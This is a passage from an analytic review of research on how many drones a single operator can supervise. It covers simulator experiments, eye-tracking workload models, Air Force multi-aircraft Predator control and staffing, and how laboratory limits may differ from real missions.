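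That advice seems premature, because they report no significance tests for these comparisons. Each accuracy figure for a particular change is based on 64 answers in the first study and 54 in the second, so its margin of error can reach 12 or 13 percentage points. The studies could easily have missed small effects on accuracy.

The workload ratings may also have a simpler explanation. People who rate a long series of similar things often stay close to their previous rating. A participant who had just rated 14 drones as a 4 might not notice that the next clip had 16, and give another 4. Ratings would then be slightly low after an increase and slightly high after a decrease, even if no effort carried over. After a large change, participants would notice the difference and rate the clip independently of the last one. Physiological measurements could help show whether participants were really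 still working harder.

Hunt and colleagues also predicted that larger jumps would move workload further from the no-change level. Larger jumps moved the ratings less, but the researchers still count this as support because it fits the idea of a reset. Participants' comments do suggest that large jumps are unsettling. Several described stress or panic when the swarm grew and relief when it shrank. On a five-point scale, participants rated their surprise at about 2.3 on average for increases and 1.9 for decreases.

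Even this task does not isolate the number of drones perfectly. If a swarm of four has one drone of each color, a viewer can wait until the end and see which color is missing. With 20 drones, the viewer has to count or remember several of each color. The researchers also point out that software could detect most real failures, leaving operators to assign tasks and deal with unfamiliar problems.

### Changing load with a fixed fleet

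Earlier experiments on workload transitions (changes in task load during a mission) kept the fleet the same and varied how many drones needed attention. *Does What We See Shape History?* (Devlin, Byham and Riggs, 2021) analyzed data from 19 students who monitored 16 drone video feeds. When a feed lit up, participants had ten seconds to report any target, a semi-transparent cube that appeared in about 20% of lit feeds. They also rerouted drones, stopped fuel leaks and answered chat messages, and one of these tasks came up every 20 seconds.

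Three to five feeds were lit at a time at low load, and 13 to 16 at high load. Participants correctly reported 90% of targets at low load and 66% at high load, and their average response time rose from 2.4 to 3.1 seconds. The mission had 16 drones in both cases (apart from any that participants let fly into a no-fly zone), so the number of vehicles cannot explain the drop in accuracy. With four feeds lit for ten seconds each, a participant could spend 2.5 seconds on each one, compared with about 0.7 seconds when 14 were lit.

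Each participant completed two 15-minute missions in which load rose from low to high five times, gradually in one mission and suddenly in the other. In the gradual mission, accuracy was 99% in the first low-load period but between 81% and 88% in later ones. In the sudden mission, accuracy stayed fairly stable. This seems to conflict with the idea that small increases are easier on operators. However, Devlin and colleagues measured performance over minutes of continuous work, while the clearest effects in the swarm study were on ratings of separate clips.

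The pace of the increase may not explain the difference, however. Low periods lasted 20 seconds in the gradual mission and a minute in the sudden one. A participant would see only one or two targets in 20 seconds, so a single miss could halve that person's score. Every low period except the first also came straight after two minutes of high load. If people need time to recover, a 20-second period would mostly capture recovery, while a one-minute period would also include the time after it.

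Devlin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scan-based eye tracking measures are predictive of workload transition performance*, used the same simulator with 60 student naval aviators and analyzed data from 40 of them. Load rose slowly, at a medium pace or instantly. The main question was whether eye movements could predict performance, and the most consistent predictor was how evenly people spread their gaze over the display:

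evenness = −Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ) ÷ log₂(number of panels)

Here pᵢ is the share of gaze shifts that go to panel i. With five panels, the result is 1 if each gets an equal share, and 0.48 if the video panel gets 80% and the others 5% each. The aviators averaged about 0.6. An increase of one standard deviation (about 0.08 or 0.09) was associated with a drop of four to six percentage points in target accuracy at all three paces.

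The researchers calculated each person's evenness from the whole mission, including the errors it was supposed to predict, so these were predictions only in a statistical sense. The accuracy figures cover only the video task. A person who looked at the other panels more often may have missed more targets but prevented more fuel leaks. Devlin and colleagues also found no consistent pattern in earlier research on transitions. Performance after a transition had improved, worsened, stayed the same or fluctuated.

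### Where pilots look for their drones

Even when drones need no attention, an operator has to remember where they are. Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2025), in *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness*, tested this with five military helicopter pilots, who sat in an attack helicopter simulator but did not have to fly. The pilots followed written instructions and used touch screens to order drones to navigate, scout or attack. They began with one drone and gradually received up to seven.

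Pilots occasionally received a message to look at a particular drone. The researchers measured how long each pilot's gaze took to move from the message to the drone. Pilots who knew where the drone was moved their gaze almost directly to it, while others first looked at a different drone, often one they had just used, or searched the map.

| Drones | Responses | Median time | Mean time | Standard deviation |
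|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 0.48 s | 0.74 s | 0.66 s |
| 3 | 7 | 0.80 s | 0.83 s | 0.23 s |
| 4 | 6 | 0.54 s | 0.68 s | 0.40 s |
| 6 | 16 | 0.75 s | 1.00 s | 0.75 s |
| 7 | 14 | 0.67 s | 0.96 s | 0.71 s |

None of the differences was significant. Shillig and colleagues nevertheless infer from the rise in median response time between two and three drones that pilots can track far fewer objects than the five to seven they had expected. But the median with four drones was nearly as short as with two. They also suggest that response times became more variable as drones were added, but the times varied almost as much with two drones as with seven.

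The researchers blame a few very slow responses with two drones on poor training, and say that the rise in response time from two drones to three would be significant without them. The pilots were still learning the system when they flew two drones, and because the number of drones only went up, practice and fatigue changed along with it. A better experiment would train the pilots first and then give them the different numbers of drones in random order. The pilots identified some targets as friendly or hostile, but the results don't show how accurately they did so.

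### A model that predicts failures moment by moment

Researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory and George Mason University tried to predict when an operator would fail, rather than how many drones the operator could manage (Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues, 2014, *Dynamic Operator Overload*). They defined failure as damage to a drone that flew through a hazard area. Their model combined changing time constraints with eye movements. Alerts given when the model predicted that the operator would not save a drone halved the rate of damage compared with no alerts.

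Gartenberg, Breslow and colleagues, in *Adaptive Automation and Cue Invocation*, describe the model's inputs, which adapt the parts of the fan-out formula to a single threat:

- the time between the moment a drone's path first crosses a hazard and the moment the drone will reach it, which corresponds to neglect time;
- how long the operator took to look at the drone, hazard or target involved, which corresponds to waiting because of lost awareness;
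- how many times the operator looked at irrelevant objects, which corresponds to waiting in a queue.

From these inputs, the model calculated the probability of damage every half second. If the probability was high enough, the hazard flashed blue.

The task was a version of RESCHU with five drones and 18 hazards, one of which moved every four seconds. Participants steered drones around the hazards and searched a photograph for an object whenever a drone reached its target. They could not steer the other drones while they searched, but those drones kept moving, so a slow search could lead directly to other drones being damaged.

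Gartenberg and colleagues ran two experiments with students to find out why the alerts worked. The first compared the model's alerts with alerts that came at similar times but flashed on a random hazard. The second compared them with alerts from a simple rule, which were given as soon as a drone's path crossed a hazard.

| Experiment | Participants analyzed | Type of alert | Average cases of damage |
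|---|---|---|---|
| First | 22 | Model | 1.86 |
| First | 22 | Random hazard | 3.95 |
| Second | 45 | Model | 3.77 |
| Second | 45 | Simple rule | 2.70 |

In the first experiment, the model's alerts led to significantly less damage than random alerts. This shows that it matters where an alert points, but the random alerts may have distracted people and led to worse results than no alerts.

In the second, the difference between the model and the simple rule was not significant (p = 0.31), and the average was better with the simple rule. The simple rule gave about 41 seconds' warning, and the model gave 27. Participants with the earlier warning more often looked at the threat, did something else and failed to return in time. Those with the later warning tended to miss the threat altogether, although that difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.07).

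Average damage with the same model was about twice as high in the second experiment as in the first, and close to the average with random alerts. Groups of students evidently varied a lot, so the experiments could have missed a modest advantage for either kind of alert. There is no evidence so far that eye tracking makes the alerts more effective than a simple rule does. Eye tracking might reduce unnecessary alerts, which could matter more with a large fleet, but these experiments always used five drones.

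### Time pressure or vehicle count

Time pressure can explain why participants saved a drone at one moment and lost one at another, whereas vehicle count cannot, because there were always five drones. Suppose steering around a hazard takes ten seconds and three drones are in danger. The operator can save all three if they will reach their hazards in 15, 30 and 45 seconds, but only two if they will all do so in 20 seconds.

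This does not show that vehicle count is irrelevant, because the number of drones never changed and so could not have helped predict failures. Breslow and colleagues report that their model generalized well to variants of the task. A direct test would fit the model to data from five drones, use it to predict failures with three and ten, and check whether adding the number of drones improved the predictions. The video-feed experiment provides better evidence for the effect of time pressure, because accuracy fell by 24 points while the fleet stayed the same size.

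Vehicle count probably matters more when operators have to discover problems for themselves. If an operator looks at each drone for two seconds in turn, one round takes 10 seconds with five drones and 40 seconds with 20. If a drone gets into trouble at a random moment and the operator has 15 seconds to notice before it is damaged, the operator will always notice in time with five drones, but only 38% of the time with 20. More drones would therefore be damaged in the larger fleet, even if the number of problems stayed the same.

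An alert can shorten that search considerably but doesn't eliminate it. In the first overload experiment, participants looked at only 61% of the model's flashing hazards, although they looked at some part of the threatened drone's situation 89% of the time. If software reports problems reliably and few occur at once, the number of vehicles may matter much less than the time available for each problem. This may partly explain why one person could supervise about 100 robots in a field program run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, although the supervisor was repeatedly overloaded.

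## Transfer from simulators to real operations

Much of the evidence on operator capacity comes from students and cadets, although the Tomahawk experiment tested Navy personnel. Professional drone operators might manage more vehicles. In simulations, experienced military operators could monitor about 15 drones for faults but struggled with more than two or three when they also had to direct the cameras or plan the missions. In 2006, the US Air Force began having one pilot fly several Predators over Iraq, with a separate sensor operator for each aircraft. By 2009, it was flying one Predator per crew.

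### Experienced operators with up to 20 drones

In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016) report four studies with experienced military operators in a laboratory that imitated a control room. After most tests, the researchers changed the equipment to address the problems they had found, then tested again. This is a sensible way to improve a product, but it is hard to tell how much each change helped because the operators also gained practice along the way.

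In the study with the largest fleets, five men with four to seven years' experience with military drones monitored only the condition of the aircraft. They checked engine, communication and other readings and tried to find the cause of any fault, but did not look at camera images.

| Display | Drones tested | Drones managed | Time to find a fault's cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| One drone on screen at a time, with a paper checklist | 5 | 5, with difficulty | 13 min |
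| All drones on screen, with abnormal values marked | 5, then 10 | 10 | 13 min |
| Values grouped into four categories | 10 to 20 | About 16 | 13 min |
| One icon per drone on a map | 10 to 20 | 15 to 17 | 13 min |
| Graphs showing how each value had changed | 10 to 20 | Up to 10 | Under 5 min in 95% of cases |

With the paper checklist, an operator needed five minutes to check each drone, or about 25 minutes for all five. Once the display marked abnormal values, operators noticed most faults within about five seconds, whether they supervised five drones or ten. Operators had taken three minutes to notice that a drone had left its route, and an alert later added to the map cut this to five seconds. These results fit the idea that the number of vehicles matters less when software reports problems reliably.

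The graphs helped operators find the cause of a fault much faster, but operators managed fewer drones with them because they spent more of their attention on causes and did not have time to examine every fault. Porat and colleagues conclude that one experienced operator can supervise up to 15 drones efficiently, but this limit applies only to noticing faults. The limit was about ten when operators also had to explain the faults, and neither figure includes time for finding targets.

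Operators managed far fewer drones when they had to use the cameras, but a second drone can make a job easier if it helps with the same target. Ten operators followed a car through a simulated city for three or four minutes at a time, using either one drone or a linked pair. In the pair, one drone positioned itself to suit the other, so the operator had to control only one camera at a time. Operators kept the car locked in view 42% of the time with the pair and 31% with one drone. The score counted the car as in view if either drone had it, so the second angle helped when a building blocked one drone's view. Many operators set one camera to a wide view and the other to a close-up without being told to.

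The same operators were then given three drones and three jobs: guarding a building, following a suspicious vehicle and scanning a shoreline. Each four-minute session had eight events, no two at the same time. Seven of the ten operators gave up before the end. However, the number of jobs had increased along with the number of drones, so this does not show that a third drone by itself is too many.

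Operators supervising three drones did much better when all three drones watched the same building. They reported vehicles entering or leaving and tracked any that looked suspicious. Porat and colleagues compared people working alone with teams that had one person per drone. Some of the people working alone had extra tools that could make a camera sweep along a line, return to a list of points or follow another drone's camera.

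| Measure | Two drones: team of two | Two drones: one person | Two drones: one person with tools | Three drones: team of three | Three drones: one person with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering vehicles missed | 3% | 4% | 3% | 1% | 3% |
| Leaving vehicles missed | 2% | 2% | 3% | 1% | 3% |
| Suspicious vehicles missed | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Vehicles reported more than once | 15% | 5% | 5% | 25% | 8% |
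| Time to settle into the mission | 10 min | 6 min | 2 min | 13 min | 3.5 min |

The team of three performed significantly better than one person with three drones, even without the tools. But the gain was small for two extra people. Out of 100 vehicles entering the site, the team would miss one and the person working alone would miss three. The team also reported a quarter of the vehicles more than once, so a commander who counted reports would overestimate the traffic. The published results include no false alarm rate apart from these duplicates, so it is unclear how often anyone reported an ordinary vehicle as suspicious.

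People working alone with four drones felt lost, and some ignored one of the videos. Teams of four spent so long coordinating that the researchers had trouble analyzing the results. Porat and colleagues now aim for two drones per operator, or three when necessary. They think one person could supervise up to six if the drones watch related areas.

### Pilots with up to five Reapers

In a 2019 NASA study of larger aircraft, *A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Monk, Rorie and colleagues had 15 active-duty drone pilots (16 according to the abstract) fly one, three and five simulated Reapers through busy Californian airspace. The pilots averaged about 1,700 hours of drone experience.

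In each 40-minute session, pilots sent their drones to areas marked on a map, kept them circling there for four or five minutes and then moved them on. Six times per session, a drone was on course to pass too close to other traffic, and the pilot had to steer it away. A warning system sounded an alarm and showed which headings and altitudes were safe.

| Measure | One drone | Three drones | Five drones |
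|---|---|---|---|
| Time to react to an urgent warning | 8.6 s | 10.1 s | 11.2 s |
| Conflicts in which the drone came too close | 0 of 86 | 1 of 90 | 2 of 89 |
| Time off course after avoiding traffic | 46 s | 60 s | 70 s |
| Unnecessary time circling, per mission | 16 s | 76 s | 214 s |
| Missions completed | 2.9 | 9.3 | 12.7 |

Pilots almost always avoided the other traffic, and the number of drones had no significant effect on how fast they reacted to either kind of alert. Monk and colleagues conclude that pilots with several drones can stay safely separated from traffic. That seems a little too confident for a safety question, because with two failures in 89 conflicts, the true failure rate with five drones could be as high as about 8%. Pilots were also slow when two drones were in danger at once. They took about 17 seconds to move the drone they were already working with and 28 to 30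 seconds to move the other.

They had much more trouble with the circling times. No alarm told them when a drone had finished, so they had to remember to check a timer. Pilots wasted roughly 2% of the flying time with one drone, 10% with three and 23% with five, estimated by multiplying the unnecessary time by the number of missions. Going from three drones to five added only about three completed missions. Unnoticed drones also caused most of the waiting in the strike experiment at MIT. An alarm or an automatic departure might have removed much of the waste in NASA's mission. The pilots wanted to set up routes and circling times in advance, and said that three drones were about the most they could comfortably manage alone.

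Pilots in NASA's experiment searched simulated video twice per session for a target such as a crashed aircraft and photographed it. The experiment did not test target identification, however, because only one drone in the fleet had a camera, no traffic conflicts occurred during the search, and Monk and colleagues do not report how accurate the pilots were.

### One pilot for several Predators

The U.S. Air Force had already tried the idea, which it called multi-aircraft control, with real aircraft over Nevada in September 2005. Its *Predators fly first four-ship sorties* describes a system in which one pilot could attack a target with one Predator while three others flew nearby on standby. Each aircraft had its own sensor operator, who worked the camera.

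Nellis Air Force Base's *Nellis unit incorporates newest Predator control system* reports that the control system became operational in March 2006 and that a crew used it on a mission over Iraq. Pilots trained during real missions, starting with one or two aircraft and moving up to three. The squadron expected them to reach four by January 2007. Its director of operations said the system allowed more flights per pilot and per control station.

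Having one operator control several drones did not become normal practice. According to SatNews' *Multiple “Flying Remotely By The Seat Of Their Fatigue Pants” Is U.S.A.F* (2009), the head of the Air Force wanted pilots to fly more than one drone at a time in May 2009, but the service was then flying each Predator with one crew at one control station. Amaddio (2015), in *The Cognition of Multiaircraft Control (MAC)*, still describes control of several aircraft by one operator as under consideration. It is unclear exactly when or why the original scheme lapsed.

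Workload may have been part of the reason. McGrogan and Schneider (2011), in *Architecture Based Workload Analysis of UAS Multi-Aircraft Control*, discussed multi-aircraft control with ten Predator pilots, some of whom were proficient with the prototype control station. The pilots said that quiet missions left them time to control another aircraft, but that following a vehicle or protecting troops in a firefight took all their attention, even with one Predator. A quiet mission could become demanding without warning, so a pilot who had accepted four quiet missions might suddenly have too much to do.

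McGrogan and Schneider built a computer model of a pilot's workload, using task times that pilots helped estimate. The model scores the mental demands of each task and adds more when simultaneous tasks compete for the same mental resources. To decide what counted as overload, the researchers simulated one Predator on a demanding mission for 12 hours. The pilot's workload was above 58 for about 10% of that time, so they rounded 58 up to 60 and used that as the threshold. The threshold therefore reflects how hard pilots already worked on a difficult mission, and nobody had observed performance failing at that point.

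In the model, a pilot with four Predators on quiet missions was above the workload threshold 21% of the time, about twice as often as a pilot with one Predator on a demanding mission. Adding a demanding event often pushed workload above 100. Messages contributed a lot, because each aircraft brought its own radio calls and text chat, and some arrived together. The simulated pilot never postponed a task or passed it to someone else, so the model probably overstates the overload. However, it also assumed the sensor operators and communication links worked perfectly, except in emergencies.

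The staffing estimates also weaken the case for four aircraft per pilot. McGrogan and Schneider estimated that the Air Force would need 45% fewer pilots if each could control up to two Predators, 60% fewer with up to three and 67% fewer with up to four. Most of the saving comes from the second aircraft. They assumed that pilots could cope with up to four aircraft.

Having one pilot fly four Predators would cut the number of pilots by three-quarters but the total crew by only a quarter. An ordinary crew had a pilot, a sensor operator and a mission intelligence coordinator, who exchanged information with intelligence staff, so four aircraft needed 12 people on duty. With one pilot, they would still need four sensor operators and four coordinators, for a total of nine. The prototype station also had a second pilot's desk, where a pilot on call could take over an aircraft during an emergency.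 Keeping someone available for that desk all the time would raise the total to ten.

### Supervising flight and confirming targets

When one pilot controlled four Predators, each sensor operator still watched one camera, so the pilot was not checking four videos for targets. The scheme provides evidence about how many aircraft one person can direct while a full team watches the imagery, but it does not show that one person could also do the sensor operators' work.

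Porat and colleagues separated driving from watching in a simulation with ground robots that scanned a border fence at seven kilometers per hour. When one operator drove a robot and another watched the fence, they missed 3% of the obstacles and 2% of the hazards on the fence. When one operator did both jobs, the misses rose to 6% and 5%, and identifying a hazard took nine seconds instead of three. Operators who only watched could handle the cameras of five robots, and they missed 4% of the obstacles and 3% of the hazards.

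Watching five robots was therefore easier than driving and watching one. The exact differences are uncertain because only three operators took part in the last two conditions, and each trial had about 100 events. If each robot still needed its own driver, five robots would need five drivers and one watcher. Those six people are fewer than the ten in five driver-and-watcher pairs, but far more than a single operator.

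Real staffing plans often combine these jobs under phrases such as "one pilot, many drones". In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Keeping the Human Involved*, an Air Force official says that people were flying each Predator and Reaper from the ground, and that this could not continue. He wanted one pilot in charge of a fleet of small, largely autonomous drones. A human would still make the decisions about airstrikes, so automating the flying would leave that part of the work to do. (The Air Force retired the Predator in 2018, so his account of current practice must be older than that.)

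### One-to-many operation in 2025 and 2026

American civil rules long prevented most commercial operators from having one person operate several drones at once. ASSURE (2021), a research alliance that supports the Federal Aviation Administration, reported that this was prohibited at the time. Its research was meant to inform possible changes for delivery, farming, firefighting and other uses. The rules may have changed since 2021.

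More recent work mostly shows what is possible in simulation. Barr and colleagues' 2025 search-and-rescue experiment used six simulated drones per person. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes software from the authors' company, MSBAI, that coordinates simulated teams of 200 aircraft. People set the goals and limits, approve important actions and can override the software.

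The figure of 200 is the number of aircraft the software can coordinate. If each aircraft needed one approval every ten minutes, the operator would have to handle 20 a minute, with three seconds for each. That might be enough time to approve a change of route, but probably not to decide whether a blurred vehicle is a military truck. If each aircraft needed one approval every five hours, the operator would have a minute and a half for each. The number of aircraft therefore means little without the rate at which they need human decisions.

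DARPA's field program with about 100 robots provides stronger evidence that one person can direct a large group of real vehicles, but it does not show that the same person could accurately check what they all saw.

None of this establishes how many drones one person routinely supervises in military or civil operations in 2026. Current military practice is especially hard to infer from the older Air Force accounts because software has since improved and small drones do different work from Predators.

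### How real missions differ from laboratory sessions

Real targets are usually rarer than laboratory ones. Porat's fence watchers had about 100 things to find in an hour, whereas a drone may circle a quiet building all day. With fewer targets, each drone requires less work, so an operator would have time to supervise more drones than the laboratory limits suggest. But those limits are probably too high for accurate identification, because attention fades in long uneventful sessions, as it did in Hart's experiment, and the Air Force video tests suggest that a larger share of reports would be false.

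Enemies also use camouflage and decoys to deceive operators, whereas many experiments used clear symbols, reference pictures or vehicles with an obvious mark. Laboratory limits are therefore too high. The best evidence comes from the Illinois pilots, who missed many camouflaged bunkers even with a single drone. But that experiment did not compare camouflaged bunkers with visible ones, and none of the main experiments tested an opponent who adapted to the operator's actions. Decoys would also take time to examine. If they doubled the time per image in the first worked example, the limit would fall from four drones to two.

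Long shifts probably make laboratory limits too high as well. The operators who checked five drones against paper were exhausted in less than an hour, while McGrogan and Schneider modeled Predator shifts of two and a half to three hours. Crews also have to hand over during a mission, because a Predator can stay airborne for more than a day. A pilot who takes over four aircraft needs four briefings at the start of the shift. But short experiments can underestimate how well teams perform. Porat's team of three took 13 minutes to settle into its mission, so a ten-minute test would have ended before the team reached its normal performance.

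Time compression probably made the limits from the MIT strike missions too low, though nobody repeated the missions at normal speed to check. Speed cannot be the only reason for low limits, because NASA's pilots circled each area for a realistic four or five minutes and still found three drones enough. Real missions also include sudden emergencies, and a slow period beforehand gives the pilot no extra time to deal with them.

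Laboratory limits are too high for operations with poor communication links, because experiments usually simulate commands that arrive at once and video that never freezes. If an operator needs 20 seconds to redirect a camera and has to give four commands, a two-second delay after each would lengthen the job to 28 seconds. An operator who could manage seven drones without the delay could then manage only five. Delays matter much less if the drone carries out a whole plan after one command. The evidence here is mainly this kind of reasoning. Porat and colleagues designed a display that predicts a robot's path, which they think could help when video arrives late, but they had done only an initial test.

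Participants in most experiments worked alone, whereas military crews share the work. Laboratory limits may therefore be too low for a pilot helped by sensor operators and intelligence staff. The Predator scheme is the clearest evidence, since pilots flew three aircraft on real missions with that support. Working with others also has drawbacks, since each additional colleague may send messages, and Porat's teams often reported the same vehicle twice. Estimates of how many people a force needs should count the whole crew, and the staffing advantage of having one pilot fly several aircraft then mostly disappears.

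More training should also raise the limits. Laboratory participants usually practiced for minutes or a few hours, while the Predator pilots expected to spend about ten months working up to four aircraft. But how much training would help is unclear, because none of the main experiments gave the same multi-drone task to both experts and beginners. Porat's operators could not watch four videos despite years of experience, and NASA's veteran pilots wasted much more time with five drones than with one. Most of that experience was probably with one drone at a time, so people who trained with several might do better.

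The consequences of a mistake are the hardest feature of real operations to reproduce in a simulator. A participant who attacks the wrong target loses points, while a real operator may kill someone. Real operators might concentrate harder as a result, as the Illinois pilots may have done for small cash prizes. They might also check each target again or ask a superior, which would leave less time for the other drones. Laboratory limits on the number of drones per operator are therefore more likely to be too high for decisions about attacks.

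Military planning offers some support for this view. The 2006 Predator system let a pilot attack with one aircraft while controlling three others. By 2011, the plans that McGrogan and Schneider used did not let a pilot attack while controlling more than one aircraft. The change suggests that planners wanted a pilot's full attention on an attack, although it was a policy choice and not a measurement of errors.

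The limit also depends on how many errors are acceptable. One of Porat's operators could watch a building with three drones if the commander can tolerate missing 3% of the vehicles there, but the same three drones need three people if the commander can tolerate missing only 1%.

### Accuracy in live operations

None of these studies measured how accurately one person identified targets while supervising several drones in a live operation, and it is unclear whether any other public study has. Porat and colleagues and the NASA team used simulators. McGrogan and Schneider assumed in their model that crews completed every task successfully, so the model could not predict identification errors. Nellis Air Force Base reported how many aircraft its pilots controlled, but not how many targets the crews found or misidentified.

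Accuracy is hard to measure in a real operation because often nobody knows what the crew missed. Investigators may discover that a crew attacked the wrong vehicle, but they rarely learn about a weapon that stayed hidden under a tree. Records of successful attacks would therefore not be enough to calculate a hit rate or a false alarm rate.

Researchers could get closer to real operations by flying real drones over a training range with known vehicles, decoys and civilian cars. The same crews could search similar areas with one, two and four drones per operator, over full shifts and with normal communication delays. The researchers would need to record every correct and incorrect report, and count everyone who helped confirm a target. Such a test would still lack the danger of combat, but it would measure identification with real cameras and aircraft.
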